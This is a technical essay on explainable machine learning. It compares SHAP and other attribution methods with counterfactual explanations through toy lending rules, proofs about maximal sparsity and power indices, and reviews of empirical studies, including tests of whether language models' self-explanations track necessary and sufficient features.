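With yes-or-no features, the maximally sparse counterfactuals are those that alter exactly a minimal change set. When features can take more values, a counterfactual can be maximally sparse even if the features it alters are not a minimal change set. For example, raising income to £40,000 might work only together with a cut in debt, while raising it to £50,000 would work alone. The counterfactual that combines £40,000 with the debt cut is maximally sparse, but {income, debt} is not minimal because changing income alone can be enough.

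### Why the scores are equal

After these adjustments, the divided frequency score and Binary CF-SHAP are equal for every feature, whatever the model.

1. Both scores are averages over the counterfactuals. This is true of Binary CF-SHAP because v is an average and the Shapley formula is linear in v. It is therefore enough to prove the equality for one counterfactual.
2. A feature outside C has the same value in the applicant and the counterfactual. Restoring it has no effect, so both methods give it 0.
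3. Start from the counterfactual, which the lender approves, and restore the applicant's values one at a time. The denial returns with the first member of C, and by maximal sparsity it stays as further members are restored. That first member gets all the credit for the order.
4. Each member of C comes first among them in the same share of orders, so each gets 1/|C|. The divided frequency score gives it the same amount.

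The published proof describes a different game, in which the denial returns only when every change is undone. This game doesn't match the definition of maximal sparsity, but the shares are still equal because a game and its dual have the same Shapley values.

The table gives the scores at Lender A for the three minimal changes, and then for a single counterfactual that fixes all four faults.

| Feature | Raw frequency, minimal changes | Divided frequency, minimal changes | Binary CF-SHAP, minimal changes | Divided frequency, all four fixed | Binary CF-SHAP, all four fixed |
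|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/12 |
| Debt | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/12 |
| History | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Savings | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

Fixing all four faults is more than Lender A requires, so the frequency score and Binary CF-SHAP differ. The frequency score counts every change equally, while Binary CF-SHAP depends on what happens when only some of them are undone.

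At Lender B, undoing the income change alone would bring back the denial. Undoing any one of the other three changes would not, but undoing some combinations of them would. If the counterfactual also changed the star sign, undoing that change would never affect the decision. Albini and colleagues use these differences to show what frequency scores miss, but they discuss them using a rule like Lender A's, where undoing the income change alone leaves the approval in place.

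Maximal sparsity makes the scores agree, but it also removes exactly these differences within a counterfactual. With minimal changes, both methods give income and debt the same score at Lender A, although only income can reverse the denial on its own. At Lender B, where the minimal changes are {income, debt} and {income, history, savings}, both methods give income 5/12, debt 3/12, and history and savings 2/12 each. Income scores higher at Lender B than at Lender A, even though improving income alone does not reverse the denial at Lender B.

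Another objection to equal division, from Belahcen and Mussard (2026) in *Aumann-SHAP*, is that it uses only each feature's old and new values and ignores those in between. Suppose approval requires nine tenths of the planned increase in income but only one tenth of the planned cut in debt. Equal division gives each feature 1/2. Belahcen and Mussard divide every change into small steps and compute Shapley values for the steps. With fine enough steps, income would get nearly all the credit, because debt usually reaches its threshold long before income does. On the German credit data, their approach changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

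### Weaker conditions

Maximal sparsity is sufficient but not necessary for the two methods to give the same scores. Suppose a lender denies anyone with at least two of three faults. An applicant has all three, and a counterfactual fixes them all. Fixing any two would be enough, so the counterfactual isn't maximally sparse. But the three features affect the decision in the same way, and both methods give each of them 1/3.

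Albini and colleagues define *equal maximal sparsity* to cover such cases, and prove that for a single counterfactual it holds if and only if the two methods give the same scores. The complicated formula amounts to requiring that all the changed features have equal Binary CF-SHAP scores, so it restates the equality more than it provides a test one could apply beforehand. For several counterfactuals, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because differences can cancel when the scores are averaged.

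They also define *weak maximal sparsity*, which is meant to exclude changes that make no difference in any combination. This condition is too weak to guarantee equal scores, because the four-fault counterfactual at Lender A has no such changes and the equality still fails. The printed formula is even weaker. Every counterfactual satisfies it, because it requires only that undoing a change together with some others restores the denial, and undoing all of them always does.

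### Other power indices

Albini and colleagues extend the theorem beyond Shapley values to any index that divides the credit equally in a *unanimity game*, where a coalition wins only if it contains every member of C. They list the Banzhaf, Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices as examples, though the Banzhaf index meets this condition only after a correction.

As Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dimensions of Power*, the Banzhaf value differs from the Shapley value in giving every subset of the other features equal weight. If a maximally sparse counterfactual changes three features, restoring one of them is decisive only when neither of the others has been restored. That is one subset in four, so each feature gets 1/4, not 1/3. In general, each gets

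$$2^{\,1-|C|},$$

which equals 1/|C| only when C has one or two members. Ryzák and Kroupa (2026), in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, prove the same formula for unanimity games. The index has to be normalised, by dividing each feature's value by the total.

The problem does not appear at Lender A because none of its minimal changes involves more than two features. At Lender B, averaging the raw Banzhaf values over the two minimal changes gives 3/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to only 7/8. Normalising this average gives 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7, which still differ from the divided frequency scores. To match those scores, one has to normalise within each counterfactual before averaging, which gives 5/12, 3/12, 2/12 and 2/12.

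The Holler–Packel index depends on the choice of game. Albini and colleagues describe it as the share of minimal winning coalitions that contain the feature. In a unanimity game, the only minimal winning coalition is C itself, so every changed feature would get 1. In the game that maximal sparsity produces, each changed feature is a winning coalition by itself, so it gets 1/|C|. The Deegan–Packel index gives 1/|C| in both games.

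The simplest index, the but-for test, compares the full record with one in which a single feature differs. It doesn't satisfy the theorem because, when a minimal change involves two or more features, it gives all of them a score of 0.

We can also apply such indices to the whole list of minimal sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) does this for minimal sufficient sets with the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices. If we average over minimal change sets instead, the two indices become the raw and divided frequency scores. This is why income's score of 5/12 at Lender B equals its Deegan–Packel score from Lender A's sufficient sets.

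Biradar and colleagues' remaining index, *responsibility*, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the feature. Applied to change sets, income would score 1 at Lender A and 1/2 at Lender B. Applicants could use this score, unlike the frequency scores, to tell whether improving income could be enough by itself.

### How much each adjustment changes the ranking

Albini and colleagues measured the effect of each adjustment on three datasets, HELOC (home equity credit, 23 features), Lending Club (personal loans, 20 features) and Adult (12 features). They trained a boosted decision tree model on each and again used the 100 nearest examples with the opposite decision as counterfactuals. For 1,000 examples, they compared the feature rankings before and after each adjustment using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

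| Adjustment | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Dividing each counterfactual's credit | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Querying the decision, original counterfactuals | 0.89 |
| Querying the decision, maximally sparse counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Imposing maximal sparsity on SHAP-based scores | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Imposing maximal sparsity on frequency scores | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Dividing the credit makes little difference because it changes only how much each counterfactual counts, not the order of features within it. Sparsity matters far more, especially for frequency scores. At 0.03, the old and new rankings have almost nothing in common.

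The choice of counterfactuals probably explains much of this. A real person whose data are close to the applicant's will usually still differ in most numerical features, if only by a few pounds or months, and the frequency score counts a small difference as much as a large one. Imposing sparsity should have less effect with a generator that changes only two or three features.

To make the counterfactuals sparse, Albini and colleagues searched through subsets of the changes and kept the qualifying subset with the least change. Once a subset failed to reverse the decision, they did not check the smaller subsets within it. That is safe for rules like the two lenders', where undoing more improvements never helps. Boosted trees may not follow this pattern, so some of the counterfactuals may not have been maximally sparse in the sense the theorem requires.

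Albini and colleagues also tested how well the scores identified necessary and sufficient features. Much like Mothilal and Tan, they either let only the top-ranked features change or held those features fixed. The SHAP-based versions performed similarly on both measures, with or without a sparsity constraint. The frequency scores varied substantially, and they advise against using these scores without the constraint.

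The SHAP-based versions differed mainly in plausibility on Lending Club, measured by how close the altered inputs were to real examples. Albini and colleagues attribute this difference to sparsity, which can make the altered inputs less realistic.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover SHAP as people normally use it, with the model's score as the output and a general population as the reference. Even when the score and the decision coincide, the choice of reference affects the SHAP scores. With the mixed population at Lender A as the reference, income's SHAP score was about three times debt's, whereas the theorem's two methods give income and debt equal scores.

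The theorem also doesn't determine which counterfactuals to use. If a generator returns only the nearest counterfactual at Lender A, both methods give income a score of 1 and everything else 0. If it returns {income} and {debt, history}, both give income 1/2, debt and history 1/4 each, and everything else 0. The methods agree in both cases, but an applicant's scores depend on how many counterfactuals the lender requested.

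Many counterfactual generators also return changes that the theorem would exclude. You et al. used five generators, including DiCE, and reproduced the counterfactuals' full effect with 26% to 45% of the original changes. Some of that reduction may have come from matching people with different counterfactuals, but the result suggests that unnecessary changes are common.

Some counterfactuals include superfluous changes to stay realistic. Suppose again that everyone with a short history also has small savings. A generator restricted to realistic people can't improve debt and savings without improving history too. Undoing only the history change would leave the approval in place, so the counterfactual that changes all three features isn't maximally sparse. The divided frequency score gives debt, history and savings 1/3 each, while Binary CF-SHAP gives debt 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each.

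## How far do the two kinds of explanation disagree in practice?

Most later comparisons build on experiments by Mothilal and Tan, who tested LIME and SHAP against two counterfactual generators. None of these tools meets the conditions under which a feature's attribution must agree with how often counterfactuals change that feature.

### Testing the top-ranked features

Mothilal and Tan used versions of the Adult and Lending Club data with eight features each, and the German credit data with all 20. They trained a classifier on each dataset and ran LIME and SHAP on 200 test cases. They then used counterfactuals to test the features ranked first, second and third in each explanation. They generated the counterfactuals with DiCE and with WachterCF, their own implementation of the search by Wachter and colleagues, which they restarted from random points to produce several results.

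As before, a feature's necessity is the share of requested counterfactuals that the generator finds when only that feature may change. Its sufficiency is how much holding it constant lowers the share found, compared with letting all features change. A counterfactual counts only if it reverses the decision and differs from the others found for that person. The number requested for each person ranged from 1 to 8.

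On the German data, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. When the 17 features outside the top three could all change together, the generators found almost every counterfactual requested. The pattern on Adult was similar but weaker. Letting all of the top three change together raised necessity, but not to 100% when more than one counterfactual was requested.

Sufficiency was close to zero on both datasets. The generators found as many counterfactuals when a top feature was fixed as when none was, and the same was true when all of the top three were fixed.

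Lending Club was the exception because one feature dominates its data. This feature is the grade the company gives each loan, based partly on the borrower's credit score. It ranked first in 98% of LIME's explanations and 73% of SHAP's. Changing LIME's top feature alone was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but no top feature had a sufficiency above 20% with DiCE.

The order of the top three features was more reassuring, because higher-ranked features were generally more necessary. The exception was LIME's second feature on Adult, which was usually education.

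### How the design affects the results

Some of the necessity scores are low because they depend on the number of distinct counterfactuals, and a feature with few possible values can't yield many, however decisive it is. Suppose the search finds every counterfactual for the applicant with four faults at Lender A.

| Counterfactuals requested | Necessity of income | Necessity of the other three features together |
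|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Only income can reverse this denial by itself, yet it scores a third as much as the other features once we ask for four counterfactuals. The loan grade on Lending Club has seven levels, so changing only the grade can produce at most six distinct counterfactuals. If we request eight, the grade's necessity can't exceed 75%. Mothilal and Tan found that the features outside the top three overtook the grade when they asked DiCE for more than four counterfactuals. This limit must explain at least part of that change in ranking.

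The comparison with the remaining features is also uneven, because it compares one feature with 17 on the German data and with five on the others. A large group of features can usually do more than a single one, however good the ranking is. A randomly chosen single feature would have been a better benchmark. I'd rely on the result from requesting only one counterfactual, which has neither problem. For most people in the German data, changing the top-ranked feature was not enough to reverse the decision.

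The sufficiency score has a different weakness. It is meant to estimate beta, which depends on how often the decision stays the same, but the score depends on whether a search can find any reversal, however unusual. For Lender A, the table compares a search for one counterfactual with random sampling from all sixteen possible applicants.

| Faults kept | Sufficiency by search | Sufficiency by sampling |
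|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0 | 1/2 |
| Low income | 0 | 5/8 |
| Low income, short history | 0 | 3/4 |
| Low income, high debt | 1 | 1 |

If we keep income low, the search can still reach an approval by changing debt and savings to sound values. It succeeds whether or not income may change, so the difference is 0. A thorough search for one counterfactual therefore tests logical sufficiency, and it can't distinguish a feature that nearly settles the decision from one that hardly matters. Asking for more counterfactuals doesn't fix this. The earlier score of 5/8 for eight counterfactuals matches sampling only by coincidence, since asking for six would give 1/2.

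A poor search for counterfactuals raises a feature's sufficiency score. On Lending Club, WachterCF often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals when the top feature was fixed, so that feature looked more sufficient than it did with DiCE.

The near-zero scores therefore show that the top features rarely guaranteed a decision, which is unsurprising because minimal sufficient sets tend to contain many features. When Watson and colleagues compared SHAP with LENS, they measured how often the decision would have stayed the same, which these scores don't show.

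In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) replaced the search with direct changes to the data. Their four classifiers use experts' ratings of seismic evidence to predict whether drilling will find oil or gas. To measure necessity, they varied one feature and counted how often the prediction changed. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from a case with one prediction into cases with the opposite prediction and counted how many switched. At Lender A, low income would have a sufficiency of 5/11 by this measure, because five of the eleven approved applicants would be denied if their income were low.

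Chowdhury and colleagues found that SHAP's ranking followed sufficiency for all four classifiers but followed necessity less well. For two of the classifiers, the features SHAP ranked second were on average more necessary than those it ranked first, and the same was true of LIME. One of these two classifiers is a weighted vote that gives the other five sevenths of the weight, so this is close to a single failure. These results fit Mothilal and Tan's view that attributions are closer to sufficiency, which their own search-based test could not have confirmed. But Chowdhury and colleagues scored each rank by averaging the dataset-wide scores of the features that occupied it, so they did not test whether a feature was necessary or sufficient for the particular case in which it held that rank.

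### Do the rankings agree?

Mothilal and Tan also compared the explanations directly, using the share of counterfactuals that change a feature as its score. They averaged each method's scores over the 200 people and calculated the correlation between methods.

On the German data, the DiCE-based scores had a correlation below 0.25 with both LIME and SHAP, and it was sometimes negative when more counterfactuals were requested. For 98% of people, the two features that scored highest with DiCE were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant supports, but LIME ranked them 13th and 18th out of 20. On Lending Club the methods agreed well, since all of them gave the loan grade a high score. On Adult, agreement fell as the number of counterfactuals rose. DiCE changed working hours almost twice as often as sex, although LIME ranked sex fourth and working hours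 sixth.

Methods of the same kind also disagreed. On the German data, WachterCF's scores correlated less with DiCE's than with LIME's and SHAP's. LIME and SHAP had similar average scores on Adult, but their rankings for individual people differed significantly. LIME tended to rank marital status and sex higher, while SHAP tended to rank occupation and race higher.

Other researchers have found similar disagreement among attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features, but with 17 features in total, about six would match by chance. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. A low correlation between DiCE and SHAP is therefore weak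 evidence that the disagreement comes from the difference between counterfactuals and attributions.

Mothilal and Tan's appendix shows how sensitive the scores are to settings. It applies each method to the earlier rule that returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, for a person with both features at 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median as reference | 1.00 | 0.00 |
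| SHAP, training data as reference | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| DiCE, share of counterfactuals | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| WachterCF, share of counterfactuals | 1.00 | 0.975 |

The counterfactual scores are nearly equal because both generators adjust almost every continuous feature at least slightly, and any adjustment counts as a change. SHAP's scores depend on the reference. With the median as reference, x₁ gets all the credit only because 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.5 is exactly 0.5, which just meets the threshold. If the median of x₂ were slightly lower, neither feature alone would be enough to meet it, and each would score 1/2.

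Mothilal and Tan used the median as the reference in all their main experiments because SHAP was slow with a larger reference. They acknowledge that this choice may have put SHAP at a disadvantage. It is unknown how much of the disagreement on the German data this explains.

### Closer agreement in later studies

Comparisons from 2025 found more agreement between DiCE and SHAP. In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) trained random forests on 4,269 loan applications and 12,316 traffic accidents, and generated ten DiCE counterfactuals for each of 200 cases in both datasets. For the loans, 76% of counterfactuals changed the credit score and no more than 20% changed any other feature. The three features that changed most often were also SHAP's top three, in the same order. The published rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.75 for loans and 0.77 for accidents. The accident figure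 is more interesting because no feature dominates in that dataset, where the three most frequently changed features each appeared in roughly a third of the counterfactuals.

But these rankings are averages over many cases, so they can hide disagreement about individual ones. Keshtmand and colleagues also looked at small groups of similar accidents. In a group with inexperienced drivers, both LIME and the counterfactuals ranked driving experience first and weather second. In a group with experienced drivers, the counterfactuals changed the type of junction most often, while LIME gave more weight to the weather.

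Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, compared explanations of individual cases by counting how many of the top four features two methods share.

| Pair of methods | Diabetes data | Heart disease data |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE and SHAP | 67% | 53% |
| DiCE and LIME | 71% | 71% |
| SHAP and LIME | 84% | 69% |

The diabetes data have eight features, so two random rankings would share half of their top four on average. Against that baseline, the agreement between DiCE and SHAP is modest. On the heart data, LIME agreed with DiCE slightly more than with SHAP.

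Conti and colleagues also tested their own feature score, which compares the altered inputs that reversed a prediction with those that did not. On the diabetes data, its top four features overlapped with those of the usual frequency score by 46%, which is no better than chance, even though both scores used altered inputs from DiCE. The method of converting counterfactuals into scores can evidently matter as much as the choice between counterfactuals and attributions.

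*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also compared explanation methods, using models for several courses. DiCE's scores were close to those from two versions of SHAP. LIME and CEM, which looks for contrasting inputs as DiCE does, were each far from every other method. The scores depended much more on the choice of method than on the choice of model or data.

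### A hospital model with 222 features

All of these datasets are small compared with many real ones, so Mothilal and Tan added a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 13 features from triage, where a nurse assesses how urgent the case is, nine demographic features, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. They used only DiCE for this model, because WachterCF can have trouble finding several distinct counterfactuals.

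LIME's third feature was almost twice as necessary as its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse. DiCE changed the severity level often enough to place it in the top ten for more than 60% of patients. SHAP's top three features were in the expected order. Sufficiency was again close to zero for both LIME and SHAP. Even with every feature free to change, DiCE found only 68% of the counterfactuals when asked for eight per patient.

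LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation with each other. Judging by average ranks, triage features mattered most with DiCE, complaints with LIME, and demographic features with SHAP. (Mothilal and Tan write that SHAP ranks complaints "much higher", but they mean larger rank numbers, which indicate less importance.) An auditor who saw only LIME's explanations might conclude that the model makes little use of race or gender, while DiCE's and SHAP's would both give reason to check.

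Complaints make up 200 of the 222 features, so without ties their average rank must lie between 100.5 and 122.5 under any method. Mothilal and Tan note that LIME and DiCE give complaints similar average ranks, but those ranks could hardly have differed much.

SHAP probably ranked complaints low in large part because the reference was the median patient. A complaint that fewer than half of patients have is absent from the median patient and from most real patients. SHAP gives zero to any feature whose value matches the reference, so it gives such a complaint zero for most patients. Mothilal and Tan gave all tied features the largest rank number in the tie, which pushed these complaints to the bottom. With real patients as the reference, SHAP might have ranked the three groups differently.

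### Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can give its reasons along with its decision, and two studies from 2026 tested such reasons for necessity and sufficiency.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages of different types, such as a request for illegal advice. The model also had to rank the three features that had influenced it most.

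To score a client feature's necessity, Pawar and colleagues replaced its value with a very different one, ran the model three times, and recorded how often the recommendation changed. To score its sufficiency, they kept the feature, marked the other 17 as unknown, and recorded how often the recommendation stayed the same. For the prompts, they deleted either the passage being scored or all the other risky passages.

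They then ranked the three named features by necessity and by sufficiency. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across the eight model settings for the adviser task, and from 0.38 to 0.87 for the risk task. In the adviser task especially, the feature whose change was most likely to alter a recommendation was often not the one most likely to preserve it when held fixed.

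The models' stated order matched either measure only partly.

| Average over the eight settings | Adviser task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Responses where an unnamed feature was more necessary than a named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses where an unnamed feature was more sufficient than a named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

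Under its instructions, the model had to consider both whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether the feature alone would determine it. A single ranking can't match both measures when they rank features differently, so some of the mismatch was unavoidable.

The last two rows probably exaggerate the problem in the adviser task. They compare the highest score among 15 unnamed features with the lowest among three named ones, and each score comes from only three runs, so some unnamed features would score higher by luck. The sufficiency score, like beta, is also raised by decisions that would have happened anyway. If a model recommends the same adviser for a blank profile, every feature of a client who gets that adviser will look sufficient.

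More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to name. In the adviser task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the named features did not improve as steadily.

Necessity also depended on the size of the change. With two of the Claude models, the average necessity of the first-named feature fell from 0.71 to 0.31 when Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another of the same type instead of one of a different type.

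In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (June 2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues compared the attributions and counterfactuals that language models gave for their own answers. The task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B each worked through ten datasets. Along with each answer, the model scored every field in the records and proposed an edit that would reverse the answer.

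The main measure of agreement was the share of the total attribution score that belonged to the fields the edit changed. Averaged over the datasets, this share ranged across prompts from 0.72 to 0.78 for the best model, from 0.28 to 0.43 for the next, and from 0.06 to 0.34 for Llama. The best model is ChatGPT-5 in the published table but Claude in the text. The text's description of how each model responded to different prompts fits the numbers only if the two names are swapped in the table. When the models scored and edited single words instead of whole fields, agreement was 0.25 or lower for all three.

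Both explanations can be correct even when the share is below 1. With exact Shapley values and the nearest counterfactual, the share for the applicant with four faults would be 7/12 (0.58) at Lender A and 10/12 (0.83) at Lender B. An edit that needlessly changed every field would get a share of 1.

Other results in the study do point to errors. When Teofili and colleagues applied the edits to whole fields and asked the models again, only 63% to 81% of the edits reversed the answer. The figure was 82% to 100% for established methods that repeatedly query the model, and for a hybrid that takes less computation because it uses the model's own explanations to narrow the search. The attributions and counterfactuals from these methods also agreed more closely. So when a language model's attribution and counterfactual conflict, a useful first check is whether the counterfactual reverses the answer.

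## Why do they disagree, and can the disagreement be removed?

Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma say the methods disagreed in their experiments because attributions are meant to identify sufficient features and counterfactuals necessary ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP gives the two properties equal weight. The methods also differ in more ordinary ways that would make them disagree even if they served the same purpose.

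### The score can move without the decision

Most attributions divide up the score, while a counterfactual only has to change the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show how far apart the two can be. In their example, a person has three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and the score is

$$A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3=22.$$

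The decision is positive if the score is at least 1. With zeros as the reference, the Shapley values of the score are 6, 6 and 10, so the third feature ranks first. Yet it never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when one of the other two features is present, and the score is then at least 1 without it. The only counterfactual sets the first two features to 0.

A feature with a small effect on the score can also be decisive. Suppose a lender denies anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 23%, and an applicant's risk is 23.1%. A feature that adds 0.2 percentage points may come last in SHAP's ranking, but removing its effect is enough for approval.

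### The average applicant and the nearly approved one

SHAP usually compares a person with a whole population, while a counterfactual compares them with someone just across the threshold. United States credit law allows a similar choice. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and its official commentary suggests two ways to find them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses both methods.

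Suppose a lender gives points for income and credit history, and approves anyone with at least 60.

| | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 25 | 37 | 62 |

The score is a simple sum, so the size of each Shapley value is the gap in points between the applicant and the comparison group. Income is the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants, where the gaps are 20 for income and 5 for history, but history is the main reason when it is with those who just passed, where the gaps are 5 and 7. Neither comparison shows that ten more points on either factor would be enough to pass.

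The reference also affects counterfactuals if a method takes the new values from it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a lender with data from Lending Club and replaced an applicant's values with average ones. One denied applicant had asked for $28,000, $16,122 above average, and reducing the loan to the average was enough for approval. They then replaced each value with one predicted from the applicant's other features, using regressions fitted to approved applicants. The loan was only $123 above the predicted amount, and the one remaining explanation was an income $32,568 below the prediction.

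### What counts as a small change

A counterfactual search, unlike SHAP, needs a measure of distance, and the nearest counterfactual depends on which measure we choose. The earlier rule returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5. For a person with both features at 1, the sum is 0.55, so it has to fall by slightly more than 0.05 to change the output. Cutting x₁ by 0.12 or x₂ by 0.51 is enough. If both features average 0.5 in the population, the Shapley values for the sum are 0.225 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂.

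| Distance | Nearest change |
|---|---|
| Number of features changed | Either feature alone |
| Sum of absolute changes | Cut x₁ by 0.12 |
| Straight-line distance | Cut x₁ by 0.106 and x₂ by 0.024 |
| Absolute changes divided by typical spread (0.05 for x₁, 0.25 for x₂) | Cut x₂ by 0.51 |

The last row uses the kind of scaling that Wachter and colleagues recommend, for a population in which x₁ varies little. A cut of 0.12 in x₁ then counts as a distance of 2.4, and a cut of 0.51 in x₂ counts as 2.04, so the counterfactual now changes x₂ and not x₁. The Shapley values stay the same as long as the averages do, so SHAP still ranks x₁ first.

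Barocas and colleagues object that a scale taken from the training data does not measure how hard a change is for the applicant. A year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Suppose an applicant needs either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender counts the raise as 1.6 years and recommends waiting. The second counts it as 0.8 years and recommends the raise, even though the applicant's circumstances are the same.

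A better scale would measure how much money, effort or time each change would take the applicant. But this differs between people, and a lender would have to learn a lot about someone's life to estimate it. Watson and colleagues' framework uses a preference order instead of a fixed distance, but somebody still has to supply the preferences.

An applicant may need to know what counted against them more than the easiest way to change the decision. Explaining what counted against them may require naming features that are hard or impossible to change. Barocas and colleagues warn that a search for easy changes could hide that a decision depended largely on race. In such a case, an attribution that disagrees with the counterfactual is useful.

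### Features that change together

Many counterfactual methods assume that a person can change one feature without changing the others. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the problem with income and length of employment. Suppose a lender calculates a score by adding income in thousands of dollars to twice the years in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns $38,000 and has been in the job for four years scores 46. If only income changes, the applicant needs to earn $42,000 to be approved.

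The applicant could take a new job at $44,000, but their years in the job would go back to zero and the score would fall to 44. If they stayed another year and got a raise of $2,000, the score would be 40 + 10 = 50, and the lender would approve them even though they had missed the target.

A search restricted to realistic changes could find this second option. Half of its four-point gain comes from income and half from the extra year. If SHAP compares the applicant with an average one who earns $45,000 and has been in the job for five years, it attributes seven points of the difference to income and two to length of employment. SHAP therefore makes income look much more important, while the two features contribute equally to the realistic counterfactual.

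Dependence between features also affects the Lending Club example. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used only three-year loans at 13% interest, so the monthly instalment was always about 3.4% of the loan. A loan reduced to the average amount with an instalment still $540 above average could not exist on those terms. Fernández-Loría and colleagues take the predicted values to suggest that similar approved applicants ask for similar amounts, but a regression that includes the instalment can predict the loan amount almost exactly, which is probably why the gap was only $123.

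Even a change that an applicant can make may not lead to approval. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time someone has followed it. A model might also score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would be denied again. Real lenders also set the interest rate, so an approved applicant may be offered a rate they can't accept.

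### What remains after aligning the methods

We can remove much of the disagreement by giving both methods the same task. Albini and colleagues did most of this by making SHAP explain the decision and use the person's counterfactuals as its reference. We can also give both methods the same permitted changes. In the rule with x₁ and x₂, explaining the decision narrows the ratio of the Shapley values from 4.5:1 to 7:3, if all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Attribution methods can disagree with one another for similar reasons, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the value function and the reference among the choices that distinguish them.

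Alignment does not remove all of the disagreement. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare three rules for a person whose features are all 1. In their comparison, SHAP explains the decision, and both SHAP and the counterfactual method replace a feature's value with 0.

| The decision is positive if | Shapley values | Minimal changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The first or second feature is 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | First and second together |
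| The first and second features are both 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | First alone, or second alone |
| All three are 1, or only the first is, or only the second is | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Any one of the three |

Under the last rule, the third feature scores 0 because its effects cancel. Adding it last makes the decision positive, while adding it second turns a positive decision negative. An applicant who took the 0 to mean that the feature was irrelevant would miss a way to get a positive decision.

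The same thing happened with a real loan application. Fernández-Loría and colleagues allowed one denied applicant to change only the loan amount and income, and either change was enough for approval. When they lowered the maximum acceptable risk by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes. SHAP gave each feature 1/2 in both cases.

### Why the scores can't determine a remedy

For the applicant with all four faults, each fault has the same Shapley value at Lender A as at Lender B when the reference applicant has no faults. Any rule that uses only these values to select which faults to fix must therefore select the same faults at both lenders.

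Lender A's minimal remedies are to fix income alone, to fix debt and history, or to fix debt and savings. Lender B's are to fix income and debt, or to fix income, history and savings. No remedy is on both lists, so the rule must be wrong for at least one lender. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the chances of being right at Lender A and at Lender B add up to at most 1.

A rule that always recommended changing both income and debt would work at both lenders, but at Lender A the applicant would pay off debt unnecessarily.

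The same problem arises beyond these two lenders, because swapping "and" with "or" in any such rule leaves the scores unchanged. Someone with the scores and a list of minimal sets still couldn't tell whether the sets were reasons for the denial or remedies.

### Would a richer reference help?

With a better reference, the scores can distinguish Lenders A and B, but other lenders can still have the same scores. When the reference is the mixed population, income scores 83/192 at Lender A and 29/192 at Lender B.

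Suppose a lender sorts the four faults into two pairs and denies anyone who has both faults in either pair. There are three ways to pair the faults, which gives three lenders.

| Pairs that lead to denial |
|---|
| Income with debt, history with savings |
| Income with history, debt with savings |
| Income with savings, debt with history |

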